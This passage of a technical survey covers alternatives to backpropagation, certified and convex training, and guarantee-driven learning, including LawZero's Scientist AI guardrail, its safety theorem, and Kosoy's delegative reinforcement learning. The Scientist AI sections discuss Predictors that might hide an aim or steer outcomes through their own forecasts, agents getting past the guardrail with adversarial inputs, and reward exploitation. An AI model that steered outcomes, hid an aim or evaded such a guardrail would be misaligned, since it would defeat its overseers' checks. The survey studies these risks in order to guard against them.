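where $\hat r_n$ is the reward of copy $n$ after rescaling. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, fine-tuned every weight of models with up to 8 billion parameters using only 30 copies per step. Their main test was Countdown, in which a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. Evolution strategies beat two standard reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, on all seven models they tried. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, made large populations much cheaper by giving each random change a simple structure. They fine-tuned a model with 14 billion parameters and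 raised its score on a 2025 mathematics competition from 7% to 33%.

These results are surprising because a random change to billions of weights almost always does harm. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, found that every altered copy can be worse than the original model while the original still improves from step to step. A small example shows how. Suppose a model has 10,000 weights, all at zero, and its reward is

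$$R(w)=w_1-\tfrac12\sum_i w_i^2 .$$

With $\sigma=0.1$, each copy loses about 50 from the second term and gains or loses only about 0.1 from the first, so every copy is far worse than the original. But two copies with opposite changes lose the same amount from the second term, so the difference between their rewards depends only on $w_1$. Averaging over many such pairs shows that $w_1$ should increase.

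Training a language model from scratch takes far larger populations. Sarkar and colleagues trained a small recurrent network that uses only 8-bit integers, with up to 1,048,576 copies per step. Its test loss was lower than that of a transformer of similar depth and width trained by backpropagation, but training it took about 180 times as many GPU-hours. The two networks had different architectures, and the transformer used plain stochastic gradient descent, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

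### Layers with their own objectives

In the forward-forward algorithm, which Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 2022, each layer learns to tell good data from bad. Good data might be pictures with the right label attached, and bad data pictures with a wrong one. In the original version, a layer's "goodness" $G_k$ is the sum of the squares of its outputs. The layer adjusts its weights $W_k$ to make goodness high for good data and low for bad data:

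$$\ell_k=\ln\!\big(1+e^{\tau-G_k(\text{good})}\big)+\ln\!\big(1+e^{G_k(\text{bad})-\tau}\big),\qquad W_k\leftarrow W_k-\eta\,\nabla_{W_k}\ell_k ,$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold. No error signal travels back through the network, which saves memory and is closer to how neurons might learn. But each layer still uses gradient descent on its own loss. *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) describes the result as a sequence of networks with one hidden layer each. That might make it easier to analyse, although existing theorems about ordinary ReLU networks of that depth mostly predict fragility.

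*Beyond Backpropagation* (2025) found that forward-forward training matched backpropagation's accuracy on small networks but took much longer and used more energy. In *Adaptive Spatial Goodness Encoding*, Gong, Staszewski and Xu (2025) were the first to train a forward-forward network on ImageNet, and it classified 51.58% of the pictures correctly.

NoProp, which Li, Teh and Pascanu (2025), in *NoProp*, introduced, borrows from diffusion models. Each block of the network receives the picture $x$ and a noisy version $z_{t-1}$ of the label, and learns to recover the clean label $u_y$ by minimising

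$$\big\|\hat u_t(z_{t-1},x)-u_y\big\|^2,$$

with more weight on some blocks than on others. Since engineers can create the noisy labels directly, they can train each block without running the ones before it. When the network classifies a new picture, it starts from pure noise and each block removes some of it. NoProp was meant to save memory and let many devices train blocks in parallel. Its memory use on CIFAR-10 was 0.64 gigabytes, compared with 1.17 for backpropagation. Within each block, though, training still follows a gradient.

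### Networks that settle

Predictive coding comes from neuroscience. Each layer has activities $h_k$ that can differ from what the layer below predicts, and the network has an energy that adds up the squared differences:

$$E=\tfrac12\sum_k\big\|h_k-f_k(\theta_k,h_{k-1})\big\|^2 .$$

Training pushes the network's output toward the correct answer, and the activities settle into a new equilibrium. Each layer then adjusts its weights to reduce its own remaining error.

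Equilibrium propagation is a more general method for any system that settles into a state of low energy, including some electrical circuits. It adds a weak pull $\beta C$ towards the right answer, where $C$ is the loss, and compares the settled state with and without the pull. If $F=E+\beta C$ is the total energy, then

$$\nabla_\theta C\approx\frac1\beta\left[\frac{\partial F}{\partial\theta}\Big|_{\beta}-\frac{\partial F}{\partial\theta}\Big|_{0}\right].$$

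In the two-weight network with $a=0.5$, $b=1$ and $\beta=0.01$, the activities settle at about 0.505 and 0.510 instead of 0.5 each. The formula gives slopes of −0.490 and −0.248, close to the −0.5 and −0.25 from backpropagation. Averaging the results of one pull towards the answer and one pull away from it gives −0.5002 for the first slope. As $\beta$ shrinks to zero, the slopes converge to those of backpropagation.

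Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (*Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, 2026) combined predictive coding and equilibrium propagation to train a 10-layer network on full-size ImageNet pictures. This was the first result at that scale for either method. Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (*μPC*, 2025) had trained predictive coding networks with up to 128 layers, but only on simple tasks. Kerjan and colleagues simulated their network on ordinary graphics processors, and it is unclear whether predictive coding would run efficiently on analog hardware. Physical systems trained by equilibrium propagation are still very small.

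An older version of predictive coding fixes the output at or near the right answer instead of pulling the output toward it. Kerjan and colleagues point out that its updates don't generally follow the gradient of any loss. This makes it a real departure from gradient descent, but also makes it harder to say what training aims for. It also did worse than the pulling method on a smaller version of ImageNet.

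### Results beside backpropagation

The table compares these methods with backpropagation on similar tasks. The Tiny ImageNet result comes from *Covariance-Aware Goodness for Scalable Forward-Forward Learning* (2026).

| Method | Task | Result | With backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategies | Countdown, 8-billion-parameter Llama | 61.2% correct | 51.3% (GRPO) |
| Evolution strategies | predicting text, small network from scratch | 3.40 bits per byte | 3.58 (a transformer) |
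| Forward-forward | Tiny ImageNet, 16-layer network | 54.5% correct | about the same |
| Equilibrium propagation | ImageNet, 10-layer network | 66.2% correct | 67.7% |
| NoProp | CIFAR-10 | 80.5% correct | 79.6% |
| NoProp | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 46.1% correct | 47.8% |

The scores are close, but the image networks are weak by current standards. Even LipNeXt, which is built for certification, reaches 85% on CIFAR-10 without extra data. Only the methods that use loss values have worked on large language models, mainly for fine-tuning.

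Even with fine-tuning, a model may score well on the new task but get worse at others. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) criticises Qiu and colleagues for concentrating on one dataset and not examining how models degrade as training continues. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) replies that large changes in the weights needn't cause forgetting, because most of them have little effect on what the model does. Neither side has a theory that predicts which abilities a model will lose.

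### Training with a provable optimum

Some models avoid the uncertainty of training altogether. If the first layer's weights are random and stay fixed, the network's output is $w\cdot\varphi(x)$, where $\varphi(x)$ is the list of first-layer outputs. Only $w$ has to be found. For squared error with a penalty $\lambda\|w\|^2$, the best choice is

$$w=(\Phi^\top\Phi+\lambda I)^{-1}\Phi^\top y,$$

where each row of $\Phi$ holds the features of one training example and $y$ holds the right answers. Kernel methods, including those based on the neural tangent kernel, have a similar formula. There are no steps, no learning rate and no starting point for $w$.

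The formula guarantees the lowest value of the training objective, but that doesn't guarantee robustness. Suppose each example has two features. The first is always 0.1 times the label of +1 or −1. The second equals the label 90% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. With no penalty, the formula gives $w=(10,0)$, which fits every example perfectly, but changing the first feature by just over 0.1 flips the prediction. A classifier that uses only the second feature is wrong 10% of the time but withstands changes of almost 1. The formula doesn't produce this classifier because the objective doesn't include robustness.

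Engineers can include robustness in the training objective of a linear classifier. The worst-case squared error from the earlier discussion of adversarial training, $\tfrac12(|r|+\delta\|w\|)^2$, is a convex function of $w$, so every local minimum is a global minimum. Standard solvers can therefore find the weights with the lowest worst-case error on the training data. With random ReLU features, there is no such simple formula for the worst change to the original input.

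Pilanci and Ergen showed in 2020 that training a two-layer ReLU network can also become a convex problem. The idea is to list every pattern in which a neuron could be on or off across the training examples. Once a neuron's pattern is fixed, its output is linear in its weights. If $X$ holds the training inputs and the diagonal matrix $D_i$ has a 1 for each example on which pattern $i$ is on, the problem with squared error is

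$$\min_{v_i,w_i}\ \tfrac12\Big\|\sum_i D_iX(v_i-w_i)-y\Big\|^2+\lambda\sum_i\big(\|v_i\|+\|w_i\|\big),$$

subject to linear constraints that keep each neuron in its pattern. As *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) explains, this has the same optimal value as ordinary training with weight decay if the network is wide enough. *A Recovery Guarantee for Sparse Neural Networks* (2025) adds that the network's weights can be recovered from the solution.

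The obstacle is the number of patterns, which grows roughly as $r(n/r)^r$ for $n$ examples whose inputs vary in $r$ independent directions. For the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10, with $r=3{,}072$, this is more than $10^{3700}$, so in practice researchers use a sample of the patterns. Convex versions exist for some deeper networks too, but *Towards Provable and Scalable Training of Quantized Neural Networks with Ising Optimization* (2025) cautions that its exact formulation moves the difficulty into one of the constraints and doesn't make training fast.

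Even a perfect solver could return a fragile network. An earlier section described 200 perpendicular training examples and a network $A$ with one neuron per class, which an attacker can fool with a change of length 0.07. $A$ has the smallest weights possible for a network without biases that fits these examples. The 100 examples in a class need a total response of 100, and a neuron's responses to them can add up to at most 10 times the length of its weights. The penalty is therefore at least 10 per class, and $A$ achieves that minimum. As $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero, the convex problem's solution approaches $A$. Allowing biases wouldn't lead the solver to the robust network $D$, because $D$'s penalty is far larger.

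In this case theory predicts the outcome of training exactly, but that outcome is fragile, and a better optimiser would only reach it more reliably.

### What evolution strategies optimise

Evolution strategies may look too random to have anything to do with gradients, but their average step follows one. Define the smoothed loss as the average loss of all the altered copies:

$$L_\sigma(\theta)=\mathbb E_\epsilon\big[L(\theta+\sigma\epsilon)\big].$$

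Moving $\theta$ moves the whole cloud of copies. Copies on the side it moves towards become more likely, and those on the other side less likely, at a relative rate of $\epsilon/\sigma$. The slope of the average is therefore

$$\nabla L_\sigma(\theta)=\frac1\sigma\,\mathbb E_\epsilon\big[\epsilon\,L(\theta+\sigma\epsilon)\big].$$

Evolution strategies estimate the right-hand side from $N$ samples, with a reward in place of a loss. Apart from sampling error and reward rescaling, the update is gradient descent on $L_\sigma$.

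For the two-weight network, the smoothed loss can be calculated exactly:

$$L_\sigma=\tfrac12(1-ab)^2+\tfrac12\sigma^2(a^2+b^2)+\tfrac12\sigma^4 .$$

The middle term favours solutions with small, equal weights. With $\sigma=0.1$, training ends at $a=b\approx0.995$, so the network computes $0.99x$ instead of $x$. *Zeroth-Order Optimization Finds Flat Minima* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that the two-point method generally has its own implicit bias towards flat solutions, where the loss rises slowly as the weights change. But flatness concerns changes to the weights, and the sharp and flat solutions of the two-weight network are equally sensitive to changes in $x$.

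For large models, even this difference from ordinary gradient descent can disappear. Sarkar and colleagues prove that the average update approaches the true gradient as the number of weights $d$ grows, if $\sigma$ shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt d$. They compare this with the neural tangent kernel, since in both cases a large system behaves almost linearly. At larger values of $\sigma$, the update keeps some effects of curvature and can diverge.

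To predict what evolution strategies will learn, a theorist would need to know where gradient descent on $L_\sigma$ leads, and also how sampling error affects the path. The missing theory is essentially the same one. (ARC's mechanistic training doesn't avoid it either, since it still uses gradient descent.)

### Certified training with another optimiser

The strongest argument for a new optimiser comes from certified training, where CROWN's tight bounds usually produce worse networks than loose interval bounds. This is partly because CROWN's bounds can jump as the network's parameters change. For a single neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+w)+1$ with $x$ between −1 and 1, CROWN's lower bound is $w$ when $w$ is positive and 1 otherwise. The bound jumps from near 0 to 1 as $w$ falls to 0, but the gradient just above $w=0$ doesn't reflect this.

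Smoothing removes such jumps. In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024), Balauca, Müller and colleagues trained a small convolutional network with a method that uses only loss values, measured on 256 altered copies of the network at each step. They then ran the same complete verifier on every network. The table gives certified accuracy.

| Pictures and allowed change | Intervals, gradient | Intervals, loss values | CROWN, gradient | CROWN, loss values |
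|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.1 | 91.2% | 87.0% | 90.0% | 91.5% |
| Digits, 0.3 | 77.2% | 74.0% | 66.7% | 74.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.7% | 34.1% | 36.7% | 39.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.7% | 21.8% | 23.0% | 22.2% |

When networks were trained using loss values, CROWN beat intervals in every row, which supports the explanation. But this method produced the best network overall only for the two smaller changes, and by at most 1.3 points. It also started from networks that gradient descent had already trained against attacks, because training with loss values takes so much computation.

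Balauca and colleagues then tried a method that averages ordinary gradients computed at two randomly altered copies of the weights. It was up to 40 times faster and worked on larger networks. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a network with 1.25 million parameters reached 59.3% certified accuracy, compared with 56.4% for MTL-IBP on the same architecture. This suggests that the benefit comes from smoothing the loss, not from giving up gradients. MTL-IBP still did better overall, reaching 63.2% on a network too large to train with CROWN's bounds.

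Unlike gradient descent, loss-value methods can train against a verifier that has no usable gradient. Balauca and colleagues did this with α-CROWN on a tiny digit-recognition network and certified 85.15% of the test images, slightly more than the 85.00% with CROWN. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (2026), a survey, describes similar work on controllers, including SMC-ES, which combines evolution strategies with statistical model checking, which uses simulated runs to test how often a controller meets its specification. Engineers can then train directly on the property they want to verify, but the guarantee still comes from checking the finished controller.

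Training without gradient descent may also help indirectly, by making it easier to train models that avoid floating-point arithmetic, whose rounding errors produced false certificates in Murray's experiments. The integer-only language model of Sarkar and colleagues is one such model, and it would be hard to train with backpropagation. A verifier would still have to account for values being cut off at the ends of the model's 8-bit range.

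### Measured differences in robustness

Few experiments compare the robustness of networks trained in these ways with that of ordinary networks. In *How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained With Equilibrium Propagation?*, Mansingh, Kucer and colleagues (2024) attacked small image classifiers with several methods at a range of strengths. On CIFAR-10, the average accuracy under attack was 58% for equilibrium propagation and 43% for a similar network trained by backpropagation. Adversarial training raised the backpropagation network's average to about 60% but lowered its accuracy on ordinary pictures. The equilibrium networks were also more robust to most natural corruptions, such as noise and blur.

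Defences that rely on settling can appear strong because they hide the gradient from the attacker. Mansingh and colleagues checked for this with attacks that don't use gradients, and found similar robustness. They also gave the network more time to settle. If the gradient were vanishing, this should have made the network harder to attack, but it became easier. These are sensible checks, but a stronger attack could still lower the measured robustness, and none of the networks had certificates.

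The comparison also doesn't isolate the training method, because the equilibrium networks had feedback connections from later layers to earlier ones and the ordinary networks didn't. Mansingh and colleagues expected this feedback to be the source of the robustness. The network that Kerjan and colleagues trained on ImageNet would make a fairer test. Once trained, it runs like any feed-forward network, and its training gradients are almost the same as backpropagation's, so there is little reason to expect it to be more robust than an ordinary network.

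In the closest evidence for language models, Qiu and colleagues report that evolution strategies were less likely than reinforcement learning to exploit flaws in a reward for concise answers. They think this is because many slightly different models have to score well, which is harder to achieve with a trick. An earlier experiment they cite, by Lehman and colleagues, found that networks trained with evolution strategies tolerated random changes to their weights better. Neither result bounds what a model will do on an input chosen to make it fail.

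*Predify* (2021) offers some evidence about the effect of feedback alone. It added predictive-coding feedback to image classifiers that had already been trained with ordinary supervised learning. The classifiers became harder to attack, but they were still far less robust than those with the best defences.

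## Which learning methods have been proposed because they come with guarantees?

Researchers have proposed several learning methods mainly for the guarantees they would bring. The most ambitious, Scientist AI, is still a neural network, and its safety theorem depends on assumptions about training that nobody has shown to hold. Researchers have firmer proofs for agents in simplified worlds and for methods that learn short, readable programs, but these methods can't yet do most of what large networks do.

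### Keeping every theory that fits

Ordinary training ends with one set of weights, which amounts to one theory of the data, even if many other theories fit equally well. Bayesian inference keeps them all. Each theory $\theta$ starts with a weight $P(\theta)$, called the prior. After the data $D$ arrive, the weight changes in proportion to how well the theory predicted them:

$$P(\theta\mid D)\;\propto\;P(D\mid\theta)\,P(\theta).$$

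The new weights, scaled to add up to 1, are the posterior.

Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who now directs research at the Montréal nonprofit LawZero, illustrated the advantage in the talk *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment* with a robot that must choose between two doors. Two theories fit everything the robot has seen. Under theory A, people die if it goes left, and it gets cake if it goes right. Under theory B, it gets cake on the left and nothing happens on the right. A learner that has settled on B goes left. If the theories are equally likely, the learner has a one-in-two chance of settling on B, and A has a one-in-two chance of being true, so people die a quarter of the time. A learner that keeps both theories calculates a 50% risk of deaths on the left and none on the right, so it goes right. More data may not show which theory is right, because two theories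 can agree on every observation and differ only about actions that nobody has tried.

A simple cautious rule is to reject any action whose risk, averaged over the posterior, is above some threshold. Suppose the average risk is $H$, the true theory has weight $w$, and the risk according to the true theory is $h$. The true theory alone contributes $wh$ to the average, so

$$h\le\frac{H}{w}.$$

If the threshold is 1% and the true theory has half the weight, the real risk is at most 2%. But priors usually favour short theories. If A takes ten more bits to describe than B, its weight is only about 0.1%. The average risk of going left is then about 0.1%, so the rule allows it, even though the bound on the real risk is 100%. The guarantee is useful only if the true theory is among those considered and has a reasonable weight.

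The other difficulty is computation. If a theory consists of 100 yes-or-no claims, there are about $10^{30}$ possible theories. Standard sampling methods move between theories in small random steps, and can spend a very long time near one good theory without finding the others. Bengio's group therefore trains neural networks to use patterns in the good theories already found to predict where others lie. However, the bound above holds for the exact posterior, which the network only approximates.

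### Scientist AI

Scientist AI is LawZero's plan for a system that approximates a posterior over statements in ordinary language. Its core is a network called the Predictor, which takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a statement that it will rain in Montréal on 1 January 2030, for which the Predictor returns 0.05. A language model instead calculates probabilities for the next word in a text.

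LawZero would relabel the training text so that the Predictor learns about the world instead of imitating writers. Nearly all of the text would become a record of who said what and when. Only direct measurements, the outputs of executed code and proven statements would count as facts. When the Predictor learns from a record that a flat-earth group said the Earth is flat, it also has to assign a probability to the Earth being flat, as one possible explanation of why the group said so. That probability should be tiny, because the claim fits badly with the rest of the data. A second component, the Explainer, proposes other explanations in plain language, and the Predictor assigns probabilities to those too. People could read and check these explanations, which would partly provide the auditable world model that guaranteed safe AI needs, but the Predictor may also rely on knowledge that never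 appears in them.

A guardrail decides whether to release each answer. The software around the Predictor asks it how likely some designated harm $H$ is if the answer goes out, and how likely it is if the system stays silent. It withholds the answer if the log-odds of harm rise by at least a chosen amount $\alpha$:

$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{release}}}{1-p_{\text{release}}}-\ln\frac{p_{\text{silent}}}{1-p_{\text{silent}}}\;\ge\;\alpha .$$

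In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce a deadly toxin. If releasing the answer would raise the chance of harm from, say, 0.1% to 30%, the log-odds rise by about 6, and the system returns no prediction. This setup resembles the car monitor described earlier, except that here the monitor is itself a network.

The last element is consequence-invariance, which means that no part of training may depend on the effects the system's predictions have in the world. A system rewarded for predictions that come true could learn to make them come true, which LawZero compares to a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then throws the game. The Predictor instead trains on a fixed dataset. It can learn to forecast the effects of its own answers, but it gets no reward for causing them.

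*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of what consequence-invariance rules out. A number $z$ goes up or down by 1 at each step. If the Predictor publishes a chance of "up" between 25% and 75%, that becomes the actual chance, so a Predictor could steer $z$. But nothing in the set-up distinguishes up from down, and a consequence-invariant Predictor has to treat mirror images alike. If it pushes up at $z$, it must push down equally hard at $-z$. It can't steer towards 5 from everywhere, because that would take an upward push at both 3 and −3. It could still steer towards 0, by pushing down at positive numbers and equally hard up at their negatives.

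### The 2026 safety argument

The argument has to show that training is unlikely to produce a Predictor with a hidden aim. It starts with the ideal case, in which the training loss is zero. This happens only if the Predictor's answers match the exact posterior, which follows from the prior and the data and has no aims. If the guardrail is good enough when it uses the exact posterior, a perfectly trained system is safe.

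That condition is an assumption, because the guardrail checks one answer at a time and small increases in risk can add up. If each of 1,000 answers added 0.01 to the log-odds of harm, the risk would rise from 0.1% to about 96%. Bengio and colleagues say that designers would have to check or assume that this doesn't happen.

Real training stops before the loss reaches zero, so the argument next considers imperfect Predictors. It sorts them into narrow bands of nearly equal loss. A Predictor is dangerous if, even behind the guardrail, using it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a chosen limit. Let $R$ be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when the weights are random, before training. Training may favour some Predictors over others in the same band, so let $C$ be the largest factor by which it increases the dangerous share. After any number of training steps, the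 dangerous share of every band is then at most $CR$. Averaging over the bands gives the theorem:

$$\Pr[\text{training produces a dangerous Predictor}]\;\le\;C\,R .$$

If one Predictor in a trillion were dangerous and training made dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common, the probability that training produces one would be at most one in a billion. The proof takes a few lines, and the hard part is showing that $R$ and $C$ are small.

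The case for a small $R$ is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a Predictor that guards a mental-health chatbot. For the chatbot to seriously harm 100 healthy users, the Predictor might have to misjudge 100 messages to each of them. If one Predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, only one in $10^{20{,}000}$ would make all 10,000. They stress that this is an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

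But errors in a network are rarely independent. If a single flaw caused all 10,000 misjudgements, and one Predictor in 100 had that flaw, 1% of Predictors would be dangerous.

A geometric version of the argument in the paper's appendix treats a Predictor's errors as a direction in a space with one dimension for each question. Suppose there are 10,000 questions, and a Predictor is dangerous only if at least a tenth of its total squared error falls on 100 particular questions. For a random direction, the expected share is 1%, and the appendix's formula gives a chance below $10^{-313}$ of reaching 10%. This assumes that all directions are equally likely, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage could collapse if harmful errors lie along directions in which the loss barely changes.

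### What the theorem assumes about training

The Predictor is still a trained network. In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in April 2026, Bengio said that LawZero can use stochastic gradient descent, with a different objective and differently formatted data. The theorem therefore needs a partial theory of training, which enters through $C$. A small $C$ means that gradient descent is not much more likely to produce dangerous networks than harmless ones with the same loss, which is a claim about implicit bias.

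Bengio and colleagues argue that $C$ should be small because nothing in the training signal points towards the dangerous networks, so training could only find them by accident. But similar accidents happen. In the earlier results on clustered data, training reliably produces fragile two-layer networks although nothing in the loss rewards fragility. Coordinated deception is a much more specific property than fragility, so these results don't show that $C$ is large, but they do show that the absence of a reward for a property is weak evidence that training won't produce it. The theorem requires only that $C$ be finite, and a $C$ as large as $1/R$ would make the bound worthless.

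Neither number can be computed in practice. A network with random weights almost never has a low loss, so nobody can estimate $R$ in the low-loss bands by drawing random networks and counting the dangerous ones. Bengio and colleagues propose searching for dangerous Predictors in a narrow band. Finding many would refute the claim that $R$ is small, though finding none wouldn't prove it. They also suggest testing whether any information available to the optimiser, such as gradients or curvature, predicts which networks are dangerous. If it does, $C$ could be large.

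The argument that the Predictor will be accurate also depends on training, because it assumes that training converges to the exact posterior on nearly all the questions people ask. It follows in one step that, with enough computation, the Predictor will almost never be confident when the posterior isn't. This is an average-case result, and Bengio and colleagues note that after any finite amount of training, the Predictor may be overconfident on rare questions.

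They leave adversarial questions outside the guarantee, though they expect the design to help. An instruction hidden in a web page would reach the Predictor only as a record that somebody wrote those words. That might defeat many prompt injections, but it doesn't stop an attacker from finding an input on which the network gives the wrong probability. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a clever agent could get past a guardrail in this way, because neural networks always make some mistakes. The planned remedy includes having the Predictor estimate how far it can trust each answer, so that the system can reject questions on which the Predictor is unreliable, but that estimate also comes from a neural network.

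LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee". The case doesn't cover misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agents built on the Predictor. The posterior can also miss a danger that the data don't reveal.

### Critics of Scientist AI

A common criticism of the plan is that it separates predicting from acting too sharply. Bengio and a different group of co-authors set out an earlier version in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). In an online discussion of that version, one critic pointed out that a network trained to rate chess moves becomes a chess player once somebody plays its highest-rated moves. A defender replied that what matters is how training selects the outputs. In the defender's view, training a system on a company's share price over several years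 would almost certainly produce a powerful agent, while training it to match fixed data makes this much less likely. The defender conceded that nobody understands training well enough to rule out an agent appearing by accident. The critic agreed with the plan's general direction, but expected its safeguards to fail once a system became far more capable than people.

Another reader in the same discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argued that because agency is useful, a method that avoids it may need more computation to reach the same ability, and the extra computation could itself make agency more likely. The reader thought that perhaps only experiments could show which effect is larger. The reader also mentioned drawing random weights until the loss is low as an example of a method that few people would consider safer than gradient descent. If those people are right,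 $R$ may not be small.

The original critic also worried that several world models could fit the data and give different but consistent answers, and that a very capable system could then choose among them. The exact posterior leaves no such choice, because it averages over all the models. An approximate posterior might leave one, and the 2026 argument can account for that only as another kind of error that has to be coordinated to do harm.

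*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critical essay, argues that a system that never acts can't learn what causes what, because correlations alone fit many causal explanations. It also argues that rivals that run experiments will always be ahead. One commenter replied that a learner can learn a lot by assuming that causes come before effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. The training data would also include the results of people's experiments. This answers the point about causes in fields with plenty of experiments, but not the concern about falling behind.

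The essay's other objection is that a truthful answer can still be dangerous. For example, a system asked how to cure cancer might correctly reply that somebody should build an AI agent to do it. The guardrail is meant to catch such answers, so safety depends largely on how well designers define harm. Bengio now also wants to build agents from the Predictor, using it to estimate how likely each action is to achieve the user's goal and a safety goal. LawZero says this work is still under way.

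Scientist AI may also arrive too late. The 2026 paper lists requirements for relabelling the training text but gives no finished algorithm for doing it, and nobody has trained a Predictor at frontier scale. Wiblin, the interviewer, reports that LawZero has raised about $35 million from philanthropists, while a frontier-scale version would cost billions. Bengio replies that even a 1% chance of catastrophe is unacceptable and that relying entirely on patching current systems would be foolish. His argument is a good reason to fund the research, but it doesn't make the assumptions more likely to be true.

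### Kosoy's learning-theoretic programme

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, starts from the guarantee and looks for algorithms that satisfy it. The guarantees are usually regret bounds. Regret is the gap between the score that the best possible strategy would get and the score the learner gets. If the best strategy earns $r^*$ per step and the learner earns $r_t$ at step $t$, the regret after $T$ steps is

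$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)=T\,r^*-\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\Big].$$

If the regret is at most $\sqrt T$, the average shortfall per step is at most 1% after 10,000 steps and 0.1% after a million. If harm lowers the score, a regret bound also limits harm.

Most regret bounds assume that a learner can recover from any mistake. Suppose a machine has two buttons. The green button always gives a reward of 0.5. The red button gives a reward of 1 in one possible world, but in another it destroys the machine and ends all rewards. No learner can do well in both worlds by itself, because a learner that never presses red misses out on 0.5 per step forever in the first world, and one that presses it even once loses all future rewards in the second.

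Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) lets the learner hand control to a human. The proof assumes that the human never makes an irreversible mistake and at least sometimes takes the best action. The learner takes an action only if it is fairly confident that the human might take it in the same situation, and otherwise hands over control. When the human takes an action, the learner finds out that the action is safe in that situation. As it learns, it hands over control less often, and its average performance approaches the best possible. The bound on how far it falls short depends on the number of theories the learner considers, not on the number of situations it could face, which may be much larger.

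This approach still requires the true theory to be on the learner's list, which is impossible for the real world because the world contains the computer running the learner. Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, relaxes this requirement by letting a theory leave some things open. Each theory is a set of probability distributions, and the learner prepares for the worst one in the set. For example, a theory might state only that a coin lands heads between 40% and 60% of the time. A bet that costs 0.5 and pays 1 on heads would then lose 0.1 on average in the worst case, so the learner declines it. Unlike most learning theory, infra-Bayesianism handles an opponent who deliberately chooses the worst case.

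In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), Appel and Kosoy prove regret bounds for learners of this kind, even when an adversary chooses a new distribution from the set at every step. They leave open whether such learners can run efficiently, though the programme aims for an algorithm that is both provably reliable and fast enough to use. AISI says it knows of no earlier work on guarantees for agents that could run on frontier-scale hardware. It suggests looking for a prior that favours simple theories and still lets a computer plan in a reasonable time. No one has built a large system based on the programme.

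Kosoy expects the theory to cover neural networks eventually. Kosoy argues that any reasonable learning algorithm, including deep reinforcement learning, must satisfy a regret bound for some natural prior. But nobody yet knows what that prior is or how fast the regret shrinks. Those answers would make up a large part of a theory of training.

### Learning programs instead of weights

Program synthesis learns by searching for a short program that fits the examples, in a language the designers choose. The result is code that people can read and ordinary verification tools can analyse.

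Some synthesis methods prove the program correct as part of the search. Suppose the specification is that the output must equal one of two inputs $x$ and $y$, and must be at least as large as both. The synthesiser starts with only the inputs 3 and 5, and proposes "return $y$". A verifier finds that this fails for 5 and 3, and adds that case to the examples. The synthesiser then proposes "return $x$ if $x>y$, otherwise return $y$", and the verifier proves it correct for every pair of numbers. This worst-case guarantee covers all inputs, not only those within a distance $\varepsilon$ of a given input, and doesn't depend on how the synthesiser generates its proposals, but it requires a complete specification.

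In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) applied a related idea to controllers. They trained a neural network, then trained a decision tree to imitate it. A decision tree chooses an action through a series of yes-or-no questions. They proved that one tree never loses a toy version of the video game Pong and that another keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart. The trees performed as well as the networks and were much easier to verify. But their inputs were quantities such as the ball's position and speed, not the pixels on the screen.

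A probabilistic program makes random choices as it runs, so it defines a probability for every possible output. Given some data, Bayesian inference can find the programs most likely to have produced them. In *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (2015), Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum represented handwritten characters as programs that draw strokes. After seeing one example of an unfamiliar character, their system had to pick out another drawing of it from 20 candidates. It was wrong 3.3% of the time, compared with 4.5% for people. But the researchers had built a lot of knowledge about pen strokes into the language the programs were written in, so the method doesn't carry over directly to photographs.

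In *Bayesian Synthesis of Probabilistic Programs for Automatic Data Modeling*, Saad and colleagues (2019) prove that, for a certain class of languages, their search samples programs from the correct posterior if it runs for long enough. They used it to model time series and tables of data. The argument for Scientist AI has to assume this kind of convergence, but their result holds for small languages and in the limit of unlimited running time.

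### When a language model writes the program

The number of possible programs limits all these methods. With 20 building blocks, there are about $10^{13}$ programs of length 10 and $10^{26}$ of length 20, and there is usually no gradient to guide the search. A language model can narrow the search by proposing programs that a person might write. If a separate checker verifies each program, nobody has to trust the model, as with AI-written proofs.

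In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023), Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a language model repeatedly improve short programs, and kept those that scored best. One program built a set of 512 points, no three in a line, in an eight-dimensional grid, compared with 496 in the best previous construction. A simple calculation is enough to check the answer.

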